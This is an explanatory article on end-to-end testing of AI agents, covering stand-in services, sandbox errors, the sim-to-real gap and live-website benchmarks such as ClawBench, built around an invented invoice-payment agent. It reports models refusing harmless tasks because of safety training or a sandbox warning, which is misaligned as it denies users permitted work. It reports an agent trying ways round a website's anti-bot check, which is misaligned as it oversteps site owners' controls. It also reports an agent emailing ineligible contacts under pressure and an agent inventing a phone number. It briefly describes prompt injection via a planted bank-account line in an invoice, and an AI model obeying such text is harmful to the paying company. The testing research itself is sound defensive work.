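# End-to-end testing of AI agents on real systems, including unattended runs

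## What an end-to-end test of an agent is

An end-to-end test of an AI agent gives the complete agent a whole task on the kind of machines, accounts and services it will use at work, and then checks what it changed there. The method comes from software engineering, where developers have long tested programs first in pieces and then as a whole. Testing the whole system matters more with agents because a language model decides during the run which actions to take, and those actions can move money, delete files or send messages. Many agents also run on a schedule with nobody watching, so a mistake made at night may not be corrected until morning.

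### The agent and its surroundings

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through tools and reading the result. In an invented example, an invoice agent reads the invoices that suppliers have emailed to a company each night, matches them to purchase orders, schedules the payments and flags mismatches for the accounts staff. A run might begin with the model requesting the list of new messages and getting fourteen. The model opens the first attachment, finds a bill for €4,180, looks up the order, sees the same amount and schedules the payment. The ninth invoice is for €4,810 but its order is for €4,180, so the model flags the mismatch instead. After the fourteenth, it writes a short summary and stops.

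The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and controls when it stops. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has over 196,000 lines of code. A good or bad result depends on both the model and the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the two together.

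The agent's environment is everything it can read or change, including files, programs, accounts, networks, services and other people's systems. For the invoice agent, that means the mailbox, the ordering system, the accounting database, the bank's payment service and the disk where it saves attachments.

A run produces a trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's messages, actions and observations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists the contents of each step as the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action that actually takes place and what the environment returns. When agents fix bugs in software projects, trajectories often exceed 40 steps.

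A tester can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the task succeeded. They also need to check the end state, meaning the condition of files, databases and services after the run, without relying on what the agent says. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether the database contains a reservation. The oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether a run succeeded. For the invoice agent, it could be a script that checks the accounting database in the morning against a list prepared beforehand: thirteen payments with the right amounts, dates and bank accounts, one flag, and no other changes.

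### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

Software engineers sort tests by how much of the system each one runs. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, applies the usual three layers to agents. Its example is an agent that finds events in a city. The researchers first call the agent's search tool directly and look at the results. Next they replace the model with a mock, a scripted substitute that always gives the same answer, and confirm that the agent calls the tool with the right city and date. They send a user's question to the complete system only after these tests pass.

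For the invoice agent, a unit test would check one part alone. It might give the invoice reader a bill for "1.250,00" and check that it returns 1250, or confirm that the payment function rejects a negative amount. An integration test would check a connection between parts, for instance that when the model requests order 7731, the harness queries the ordering system for that order and returns the reply unchanged. Kohl and colleagues warn against mocking too much, because a test that mocks every component on both sides of a connection shows almost nothing about how they fit together.

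An end-to-end test would start the agent the way the nightly schedule does, let the real model work through the whole mailbox, and then check the accounting database. Suppose a supplier sends a reminder with the same invoice attached. The invoice reader extracts the amount correctly, the ordering system reports an open order for that amount, and the payment function schedules a valid payment, so the company pays twice even though each part worked correctly.

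"Agentic testing" often means using an agent to test other software, rather than testing the agent itself. Slack's *Agentic Testing* (2026) describes more than 200 automated runs of this kind. In most of them, an agent operated Slack's messaging product in a browser to check whether a user could, for example, reply in a thread. The two kinds of testing overlap in practice, because a run can fail on either the agent's side or the product's. Many of the failures in Slack's less reliable set-up came from sign-in errors, timeouts and unstable sessions in the layer between the agent and the browser. But a team that wants to know whether its invoice agent is safe to deploy is testing the agent, and has to keep the rest of the system in a known condition.

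### Degrees of realism

Tests resemble real use to different degrees. *Larger Testing*, Graves's chapter in Google's 2020 book on software engineering, calls this resemblance fidelity and draws a scale with production, the system in actual use, at the top. Tests higher on the scale cost more, and those near the top also carry a greater risk of doing damage. For agents, it helps to distinguish six degrees of fidelity.

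Fixed replies are the least realistic. Whenever the invoice agent looks up an order, the test returns an answer that somebody wrote or recorded in advance. Graves explains that Google's engineers record the traffic to outside services during a large test and replay it in smaller ones. If a request no longer matches the recording, the test cannot pass until someone makes a new one. An agent's requests can easily stop matching, because it may word its queries differently each night. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) also argues that in company workflows the right reply often depends on the user's situation, the policies in force and what happened earlier, none of which affect a fixed reply.

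Simulated services respond to what the agent does, so if it schedules a payment, a later query shows that payment. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built five such services, modelled on Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Each has a database that testers can reset and compare before and after a run. The customer-support study used a cheaper method, in which a language model generated the replies of 281 tools from a production catalogue. It avoided the live tools for reasons that would apply to most companies: live services limit the number of requests, a test can change real customer data, and often no separate test environment exists.

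On a sealed machine, the agent uses the real software but cannot reach outside systems. The invoice agent would work in the actual accounting program, including its pop-up windows and slow start, but could not connect to the bank. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, runs real applications on virtual machines (computers simulated in software), then uses scripts to inspect files, settings and database contents.

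A staging copy is a second installation of the organisation's systems, configured like production but using test data. It often exists already, so using it takes little extra work, though Graves notes that tests in a shared environment can interfere with other people's work. Huo and colleagues include a full run in staging in their deployment checklist.

The next degree is a live system with the final action blocked. A live system is one in actual use, where an action can affect real people, money or data. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different benchmark from *ClawsBench*) sent agents to 144 real websites to place orders and file applications, and intercepted the one request that would have completed each task. In a test like this, the invoice agent would log in to the real bank and fill in the real payment form, and the interceptor would stop the form before it reached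 the bank. This protects only against the action that somebody thought to block, so a query that the agent emailed to a supplier halfway through would still arrive.

The last setting is a live system with real effects, where the payment goes through. The test then relies on the bank's real behaviour instead of assumptions about it, but any fault it uncovers has already caused harm.

Real projects mix these degrees. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) kept its agents off the internet and ran local servers for most tools, which also allowed timestamps to be set to suit each scenario, but it connected to a real Slack workspace because Slack is hard to reproduce locally. Such mixtures also make it harder to decide what to call the test. Anything that replaces a real dependency is a stand-in, and a test of one part, or of an agent surrounded by stand-ins, is an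 isolated test. Tests that use fixed replies or simulated services are clearly isolated, even when the whole agent takes part. "End-to-end" becomes a fair description for tests on the sealed machine and for more realistic ones, although the sealed machine still needs a stand-in for the bank.

An end-to-end test can be attended or unattended, a distinction long used in office automation. Microsoft's *Run desktop flows*, a training page for its Power Automate product, describes an attended mode, in which a signed-in user can step in when the automation needs a decision, and an unattended mode for work that requires no interaction. In unattended mode, according to Microsoft's *Run unattended desktop flows*, the software signs in to the machine by itself, runs, signs out and reports its activity. Likewise, an agent's run is unattended if nobody watches it and nobody is available to answer its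 questions, approve its actions or stop it, even if someone reads the log the next day.

A test can be attended or unattended at any degree of realism. A developer can leave the invoice agent running alone overnight on a sealed machine, where it can do no harm, or supervise it on the live bank account and approve each payment by hand. The second test uses a more realistic bank account, but its supervision is less realistic because no developer will watch the deployed agent.

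### Why these tests are hard to run

The first of several difficulties Huo and colleagues name is that an end-to-end test needs a system that is deployed or nearly so. Testing the invoice agent on a whole night's work requires a mailbox with plausible invoices, a ledger with open orders, and suppliers whose details match. If a team lacks some of these and uses stand-ins, it is hard to say whether the result is an end-to-end test or a large integration test.

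Checking side effects is a second obstacle. The evidence of success is spread across files, database entries and calls to outside services, and it may build up over many steps. Confirming that thirteen payments exist is relatively easy, but the oracle also has to detect unwanted changes, such as a fourteenth payment, an overwritten supplier record or an attachment saved to a public folder. This is harder because the list of things that should not have changed is open-ended.

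Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so the same test can pass today and fail tomorrow with no change to the agent. The developer then has to work out whether the cause was a defect, chance in the model's output or something in the environment. Slack's engineers found that only about 20% of runs followed exactly the same sequence of actions, even after discarding trivial differences such as waits and screenshots. The instructions were the same and the agents mostly reached the goal, so an oracle that accepts only one path would fail many good runs. Huo and colleagues conclude that correctness for an agent is often a property of the whole spread of its behaviour, which a single expected answer cannot capture.

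Replaying a failure is harder still. Developers want to reproduce a failure so they can fix it, and then keep the case as a regression test. To do this, they must control, or at least record, everything that varied, including the model's output and the state of outside services. Huo and colleagues find that current testing tools give little help with this. By the time someone investigates the invoice agent's double payment, the mailbox has changed and the order has closed. The cause may also come long before the symptom. In a trajectory of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

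### What developers test today

Two studies bear on how much testing of this kind developers do despite these obstacles. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the test functions that developers write. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and also covered documentation, configuration and safeguards.

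The team searched the code-hosting site GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", and added curated lists and related projects. Repeating the searches in May 2026 returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. To stay in the set, a project needed at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity), a connection to a language model, a program that users could run or install, and at least one way for the model to act, such as running commands or editing files. Nearly half of the projects in the final set are coding assistants or agents that automate software engineering.

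Reviewers then coded each project on four layers: where the agent can act, which safeguards limit it, which tests exist, and which chains of events could lead from a model's decision to something sensitive, such as an action that needs approval in interactive use but is reachable through another mode. They had to base each label on something visible in the project's files. They developed the categories as they worked and settled doubtful cases by discussion, but did not measure how often they agreed independently, so the counts for the vaguer categories may be somewhat imprecise.

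| Kind of test | Projects (of 157) | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% | OpenHands: cleanup removes stale sandboxes |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | Browser Use: the agent cannot open a prohibited site |
| Evaluation, benchmark or red-team-like paths | 78 | 49.7% | Gemini CLI: the model picks the expected sequence of tools |
| Prompt-injection or adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% | Hermes Agent: attacks on scheduled tools |

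A project can appear in several rows. The study doesn't count end-to-end tests separately. The third row is the closest, since it covers behaviour that appears only when a model chooses actions over one or more steps, and about half the projects have such tests. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system. One such attack is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions, such as an invoice with a line telling the agent to use a new bank account. Among the projects where the reviewers saw a need for tests against untrusted content, 97.8% had none.

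These figures show only which tests are present in public files. Dai and colleagues did not measure whether the tests work, and they could not see private test suites or the checks that a hosting company runs. The 87.3% may therefore overstate how well the field tests its agents, and the 5.1% may somewhat understate it.

Xiong and colleagues studied ten large agent systems whose test suites they could run. They looked at the harness code that depends on the model's output, where an odd reply can do the most damage. The existing tests execute 44% of those lines on average, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. When the team planted small faults in that code, the tests caught about a third of them. New tests they generated for the same code exposed 122 bugs in the current versions, 88 of them previously unknown.

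That is an argument for better unit and integration tests, which end-to-end tests cannot replace. A benchmark that scores only the finished task doesn't measure how much of the harness ran. The invoice agent could complete a week of nightly test runs without reaching the code that handles a malformed tool call.

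## How stand-ins for real systems hide failures

Isolated tests can also miss faults because they check the agent against a developer's expectations. A developer who builds a stand-in for the ordering system makes it behave as they expect the real one to. If the real system behaves differently, the developer learns little from a pass about how the agent will cope.

### How a fault gets past the test

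The documentation for the bank's payment service describes a request to schedule a payment and a reply with a confirmation number. The developer writes a stand-in that accepts the request, stores the payment and immediately returns a number. The invoice agent schedules its thirteen payments, the oracle finds thirteen correct entries in the stand-in's database, and the run passes.

One night after deployment, the real service takes 40 seconds to reply. The harness stops waiting after 30 seconds and passes the agent a timeout error. The agent submits the payment again, and the bank now has two payments of €4,180. The agent retries payments without checking whether the earlier attempt went through. It had this fault throughout testing, but no test could trigger it because the developer never programmed the stand-in to reply slowly.

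A stand-in can hide other departures from the expected behaviour in the same way. The real ordering system might return orders fifty at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page would flag good invoices as having no order. An update might change the format of amounts from 4180.00 to "4.180,00". The mailbox login might expire after an hour, and the agent might mistake the sign-in page for an empty inbox. The bank might have an undocumented rule that rejects any payment reference containing an ampersand, so payments to Weber & Sohn would fail.

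A stand-in is more likely to hide a failure when the same person writes both it and the agent's instructions. If that person wrongly believes that the bank expects dates with the day before the month, both will use that order, and the test will pass even though the order is wrong for the real bank.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how closely a stand-in built from documentation matches the real service. They simulated 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars, and tested the simulation against 50 recorded calls to the real Lark, half of which had succeeded. Before each comparison, they gave the stand-in the same data the real account had held, so that missing records could not explain a difference. The stand-in matched Lark on whether the call succeeded in 29 cases, or 58%, which is not much better than guessing. It rejected 13 of the 25 calls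 that Lark had accepted and accepted 8 of the 25 that Lark had rejected.

A wrong acceptance is more likely to go unnoticed than a wrong rejection, because it lets a faulty agent pass and gives nobody a reason to look. When a wrong rejection makes a sound agent fail, somebody will probably investigate.

Wang and colleagues explain that documentation often leaves out implicit constraints and error handling. To build a second stand-in, they sent the real service many calls, including invalid ones with wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range values and contradictory settings. A language model then wrote the stand-in's code from the recorded replies. This version agreed with Lark in 47 of the 50 cases and wrongly accepted only one call. The comparison covers only one service, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

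### Checking stand-ins against real accounts

Li and colleagues also compared the five simulated services in ClawsBench with the real ones. They sent requests to real accounts in March 2026 and saved 169 pairs of requests and replies. They checked whether the simulated services returned the same fields and data types, gave the same kind of reply when there were no results, and changed the same data after an edit. A set of 328 automated tests repeats these checks. The team found 11 recurring types of bug through the comparison and fixed them before testing any agents.

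| Where the bug appeared (most frequent first) | How the stand-in and the real service differed |
|---|---|
| Reply after a change | The stand-in returned the whole record, the real service only part of it |
| Empty fields | The stand-in included them, the real service left them out |
| Format options | The real service returned different fields for different formats |
| No results | The two returned empty replies with different structures |
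| Default values | The stand-in returned every field, the real service omitted defaults |
| Lists | The stand-in gave full details of each item, the real service gave fewer |
| Kinds of record | Built-in and user-made mail labels, for example, have different fields |
| Built-in items | The stand-in lacked items that are always present in the real service |
| Nested data | The stand-in flattened or missed the inner levels |
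| Side effects | The stand-in changed its data by the wrong rules after an action |
| Computed values | The stand-in stored a fixed value that the real service calculates |

In four of these classes (replies after a change, empty fields, default values and lists), the stand-in returned more than the real service did, which is more dangerous than returning less. The invoice agent might get a supplier's bank account from a list of search results in the test, but the real list may contain only names and totals.

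Li and colleagues also logged 65 quirks, meaning surprising behaviours specific to one service. Google Docs had the most, with 16, even though its programming interface has only three methods. Such quirks are hard to guess, which is a good reason to record the real services' replies.

The Slack stand-in covers 45 of the 83 methods in the real interface. None of the five stand-ins imitates rate limits, slow replies or several people changing the same data at once. The team also cannot say whether simpler stand-ins would have produced different scores, so it is unclear how much this work improved the benchmark's results.

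A stand-in can also cause behaviour that the real service would not. The simulated services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, it refused to continue because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. It carried on after the same warning in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models in OpenClaw, at 7%, and Li and colleagues attribute part of this to its refusals. The warning therefore probably made the model look safer than it would on a real account.

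### Four silent errors in one sandbox

Some faults in a stand-in produce no warning or error. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) reports four from a test of whether an agent would email people its firm had no right to contact. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with 415 invented contacts. The agent worked for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager and had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who qualified as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In most versions of the test, a simulated manager pressed it to reach more people.

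During the pilot runs, the sandbox returned wrong results in four ways:

- If a search used syntax that the sandbox did not recognise, the agent got an empty list instead of an error and concluded that nobody matched.
- If the agent misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored that filter and returned the entire database.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent could not detect its own mistakes.
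- The sandbox kept contacts in the order in which a script had generated them. A widened search returned the fifty most compliant records, and the agent could not reach ineligible people whatever it tried.

The problem with the order of the records hid the behaviour that the study was meant to measure. Voroshilov found it by examining the sandbox for ways it might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. The errors invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. The repaired sandbox reports such failures, and a script of 15 checks confirms the corrections before each run.

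In the final study, after the repairs, an agent whose instructions did not mention the eligibility rules contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. With the original ordering, the same agent could have appeared to follow the rules.

The invoice agent could run into the same problem. In a hypothetical test, a large supplier has 300 orders in the simulated ordering system. The developer's script created the open orders before the closed ones, and a search returns the first fifty. When an invoice has no order number, the agent wrongly searches all of the supplier's orders instead of only the open ones.

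The developer's test includes a reminder for an invoice that the company has already paid. The agent searches the stand-in ordering system, gets fifty open orders, finds no match and flags the reminder for the staff. This is correct, so the run passes. But the real ordering system lists the newest orders first, whether open or closed. There the agent finds the closed order for €4,180, sees that the amounts match and pays the supplier again.

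The developer could have caught the problem by searching for an order known to be closed, or by shuffling the records before each run. Repeating the test unchanged would not have helped, because each run would have returned the same fifty orders.

### Four places where test and deployment differ

Robotics researchers have long faced a similar problem, because a controller that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot. They call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It defines the gap as the agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. An agent that completes 95% of its simulated overnight runs and 80% of its real ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

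To locate the causes, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. In it, an agent observes something and acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The test can differ from deployment at each of these steps.

| Point of difference | Typical causes | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Typing errors, other languages, poor scans, irrelevant text | The test uses clean English invoices, but suppliers send crooked scans in Polish |
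| What it can do | Redundant tools or tools with similar names | The test offers one payment tool, but the real harness also offers instant transfers |
| How the environment responds | Timeouts, incomplete replies | The bank accepts a payment but replies too late |
| What counts as success | Delays, fees and other costs that the test ignores | The test counts correct payments, but the company also pays for each instant transfer |

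The paper mainly sets out a research agenda and gives detailed figures for only one gap, observation. In tests where users wrote in different languages, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and the open model Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in the user's language where the service expected English. Newer models may do better, but a team that tests only in English would not see this failure.

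The classification is useful as a checklist. Most of the bugs in ClawsBench's stand-ins affected what the agent observed, whereas the calls that the Lark stand-in wrongly accepted were errors in how the environment responded. Copying the format of every reply therefore fixes only part of the problem, and a test would still mislead if it gave full marks for an expensive or late payment.

### Why small differences matter in long tasks

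A stand-in that is slightly too forgiving can have a large effect on a long task. If a run has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the run, then the whole run succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For a run of 40 steps:

- at 99% success per step, 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about 67% of runs succeed
- at 99.9% success per step, 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96, so about 96% of runs succeed

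To complete 99% of 40-step runs, an agent can make only about one error in every 4,000 steps. A test of single steps would need thousands of trials to measure such a low error rate accurately.

Suppose the invoice agent succeeds at 99.9% of its steps on stand-ins that never time out. If 1% of calls time out in deployment and the agent fails each of those steps, its success rate per step falls to about 98.9%, and its success rate over 40 steps falls from 96% to 64%.

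This calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never recovers from errors, though real agents often do. If the agent corrects a share *r* of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At 99% success per step, correcting half of the errors raises the run's success rate from 67% to about 82%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 96%. Recovery therefore matters as much as avoiding errors, but a stand-in that never fails gives the agent no outside failures to recover from. Silent errors are especially harmful because the agent doesn't know there is anything to correct.

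Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose a run has 40 steps, and the ordering system is down one night in a hundred but otherwise works perfectly. Each step succeeds 99% of the time on average, and so does the whole run, because all the errors fall on the same night. At the other extreme, every error falls in a different run, so a 1% error rate per step spoils 40% of runs. Without recovery, the success rate is therefore between 60% and 99%, and it is towards the lower end if errors are independent.

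An average can also hide an error that recurs in the same case. If the bank's ampersand rule is the only problem, Weber & Sohn never gets paid on time, even though nearly every other supplier does. An early mistake can also cause others later in the same run, for instance when the agent saves a wrong supplier number in its notes and uses it for the rest of the night. The simple formula counts that run as one failure, however many payments go wrong.

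### The case for stand-ins

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClawEnvKit* that stand-ins are good enough for measuring an agent's skill with tools. Their reasoning is that a stand-in with the same addresses, parameters and reply structures as the real service requires the same skills, so an agent that sends a valid email request to a simulated Gmail has shown it can do so on the real one. Their software turns a written description into a test task with simulated services, and it generated 1,040 such tasks for about $80 in model fees. The simulated services also deliberately return errors or delays on a quarter of calls.

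To check the scoring in ClawEnvKit, Li and colleagues examined 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4. In 43 of them, the agent had used a wrong parameter name and the service had rejected the call. The agent had also made real mistakes in the other nine, so none of the 52 runs was marked down for a valid alternative solution. This is good evidence that the stand-ins catch real faults, and it shows the value of rejecting unknown parameter names, which Voroshilov's first sandbox ignored. But the team examined only low scores. They did not check whether some high-scoring agents would fail on a real service, which matters more for deployment.

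The other evidence is that agents' scores on the full set of 1,040 tasks and a smaller set of 104 reportedly differed by no more than 2%. The published results don't fully support this, since the model MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the smaller one. Even perfect agreement would not show that the stand-ins behave like the real systems, because both sets use the same stand-ins and would share their errors.

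Li and colleagues concede that the stand-ins leave out the complications of authentication and changes to real interfaces over time, but they argue that neither affects the core skills they measure. They also call simulated services the most significant gap between ClawEnvKit and real deployment, and warn that an agent that scores well may still fail on real services if it has learned to exploit predictable replies. Both positions are reasonable if the claim is only about skill. The argument that the stand-ins share an interface with the real services is weaker when applied to deployment, because the real interface includes undocumented rules, as the Lark comparison showed.

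The stronger argument for stand-ins is that they allow tests that live systems don't. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 well-known websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber. They point out that live sites change constantly and that a tester cannot make one run out of stock, slow down or fail on request. On their copy of Uber, a tester can make the search for a driver fail, delay it or change the price. The copies also keep all data and dates fixed so that every agent faces the same conditions. For the same reason, Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and signed the agent in beforehand, so it never meets an expired login.

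Fixed conditions also make failures easier to explain. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and others, simulates 35 services with 809 tools. Each run of a task starts with identical data, and the same actions always have the same effect on the services. When the team repeated a task with the same model and harness, the outcome still differed in 21.7% of comparisons. Since the services did not change, the variation must come mainly from the models, including those that play the user and judge the results.

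Yang and colleagues worked from documentation and checked the simulated services with about 33,000 unit tests and several rounds of human review. Unit tests can show that a stand-in does what its developers intended, but confirming that it behaves like the real service requires comparing the two.

### Choosing a test for each kind of fault

Fixed replies are best for catching faults within a single step, such as misreading "1.250,00" or mishandling a known error message. Tests that use them take little enough time and computing power to run after every change to the code.

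Simulated services are better for finding faults in a series of decisions, such as the invoice agent paying against a closed order, stopping after the first ten invoices or obeying an instruction hidden in an attachment. They are also the right place to test rare events and anything that would cause harm on a live system, and they allow a fair comparison between two versions of an agent.

If a fault depends on behaviour that the stand-in's author didn't know about, only a test on the real software can reveal it. Running the real accounting program on a sealed machine can reveal an unexpected pop-up or a rule about which entries the program accepts. A staging copy can expose missing permissions and faulty connections between the company's own systems if its settings match those in production.

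The agent has to use the live service to expose faults caused by changed formats, current request limits and undocumented rules at the bank. Some of these faults appear even when the tester blocks the final action, as in ClawBench, but blocking a payment hides any rejection that the bank would issue only after receiving it. Live tests are also poor at finding rare faults, since the tester doesn't learn how the agent handles a timeout if none occurs during a week of testing.

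The two approaches work best when developers update the stand-in with what they discover on the live service. Once the developer learns about the ampersand rule, they can add it to the simulated bank, and every later version of the invoice agent will have to pay Weber & Sohn there before it goes live.

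## What runs on live systems have shown

In spring 2026, the best model in ClawBench completed a third of the benchmark's tasks on real websites. The same model scored about two-thirds on WebArena, a benchmark whose websites run on the testers' own machines. The published results don't show that using real websites caused the difference, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and a different harness later raised the model's ClawBench score by more than 20 percentage points.

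### How ClawBench tests agents on real websites

Zhang and colleagues released ClawBench in April 2026, with 153 tasks on 144 live websites. Participants named websites they use regularly and proposed tasks they might give an agent there, such as ordering a meal, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Completing any of the tasks would change something on the site. The tasks in earlier benchmarks on live websites mostly involved looking things up, which is safer and easier to score.

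One task is to order a single Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts". The user is a fictional person named Alex Green. The agent receives his address, date of birth and CV, along with a fake credit card and a new email account. It has 30 minutes and is authorised to open accounts, fill in forms and send messages, with instructions not to ask for confirmation.

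Before any agent tries a task, a person completes it in the same browser set-up. This run confirms that the task is possible and provides a correct example for comparison. The person also uses it to identify the request that would commit the user, which is the message the browser sends to the website's server after a click on "Place order" or "Submit". During an agent's run, software attached to the browser checks for a request with the same address, type and required fields. When it finds one, it saves the contents and blocks the request from reaching the server. Everything else goes to the real site. In the human runs, the software blocked every final request it was meant to catch and did not block any ordinary navigation.

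Each run produces five synchronised recordings: a video of the session, screenshots of the steps, the web traffic, the agent's messages, and its clicks and keystrokes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the run as a pass or a fail by comparing these recordings and the blocked request with the human run. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result. An agent that does everything correctly until a site requires phone verification can still pass, but one that cannot get past a CAPTCHA fails.

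To check this judge, Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human reviewer's on all 153 runs by each of two models. The judge and reviewer agreed on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the second figure overstates the judge's reliability. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they did not agree on a single pass. A judge that failed every run would have matched the reviewer on 140 runs, or 91.5%. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and the reviewer passed 53, with 47 in common. The judge therefore gives a reasonable score for a model that often succeeds, but its list of successes is nearly useless for a model that rarely does.

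The judge can also follow the human reference run too closely. One task asked for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets from DoorDash. The agent put the 20-piece box in the basket, and the judge faulted it for not choosing two boxes of ten, apparently because the person in the reference run had ordered those. The agent failed anyway because it never completed the checkout.

### Scores and causes of failure

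Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in OpenClaw, once per task.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Median tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 4 |
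| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 16 |

All eight models failed on 68 of the tasks, and no task was completed by all eight. The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 ended the run itself 85 times, and in at least half of its runs the browser sent no web requests. Zhang and colleagues report that agents sometimes refused harmless tasks because of their safety training, which may explain many of these exits. GPT-5.4's 6.5% score is therefore poor evidence of how well it can use a website. GLM-5, by contrast, ran out of time in 69 runs. The median human run took less than four and a half minutes.

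For Sonnet 4.6, the team read through 26 of the failed runs and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per run:

- Anti-bot defences, such as a CAPTCHA, blocked the agent (8 runs).
- The agent stopped before submitting (7).
- It got stuck at sign-in or registration (5).
- It chose the wrong version of a product (4).
- It repeated the same actions on a changing page until time ran out (3).
- It invented information, such as a phone number on the website of the charity Make-A-Wish (2).

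Websites can easily recognise these agents because they type a character every 3 to 16 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for a person, and never move the mouse across the page. When a site blocked them, some agents switched to another. GLM-5, asked to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, correctly identified the anti-bot check, tried several ways round it, and then began searching a different site.

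Zhang and colleagues interpret the runs that stop before submitting as hesitation over the final step. At least one of their examples probably has another cause. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 had put the right two products in the basket and was typing the delivery address when the run ended, less than three minutes in. The shop's software had sent a draft of the order with the address still blank, and this draft matched the pattern the test uses to detect the final request. According to the project's documentation, a match also shuts down the agent. If the test's software worked as described, it stopped the agent in the middle of a word, and the agent was then penalized for not finishing. That would be an infrastructure error, a failed run caused by the testing machinery rather than the agent.

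### Side effects that remain

Blocking the final request works only if a single request commits the user. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded tasks where more than one step has a lasting effect, along with paid subscriptions, open-ended changes to account settings and real payments that they could not safely intercept. They also excluded sites that require a code sent to a phone or an identity document check.

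Much of the invoice agent's work would fall outside these limits, because it schedules thirteen payments in a night and each one is final. If the test stopped at the first blocked payment, it would miss the other twelve. In a long task, blocking an action also changes what the agent sees afterwards. If the test blocked each payment and let the agent continue, the agent would find no scheduled payments when it checked the bank, and it might reasonably conclude that something had gone wrong and submit them all again.

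Even in the tasks that remain, agents affect the site before they reach the final step. They registered accounts under the name Alex Green on real sites, including the scheduling site Doodle. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 other requests of types that can change data on a server. Nearly all were advertising, tracking or technical traffic. They manually inspected 464 that contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" and found none that committed the user to anything irreversible.

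This is reassuring about orders and payments, but a search for those words could miss a message to a stranger. In one run, an application on Zillow turned into a contact message on another property site. The software checked for the Zillow request, so it would not have stopped that message if the agent sent it.

Some tasks have no block on the final request. According to the project's documentation, when a site requires payment, the pattern used to identify the request to block is a placeholder that matches nothing. The Pad Thai task is one of these, so a completed order would presumably reach Uber Eats and fail there because the card is fake. This may partly explain why the software blocked a request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, although the judge passed about 215. In at least about half of the runs it passed, the judge had no blocked request to examine and relied on the other recordings.

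### How much of the gap comes from realism

Zhang and colleagues compare Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% on ClawBench with its 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, and its 66.4% on WebArena-Verified. They conclude that success in controlled benchmarks does not transfer to live websites. That may be true, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison does not establish how much of the gap comes from the websites being live. Almost all ClawBench tasks involve filling in long forms with a particular person's details, while the other two mix many kinds of task. A copy of Uber Eats with the same forms might be nearly as hard as the live site.

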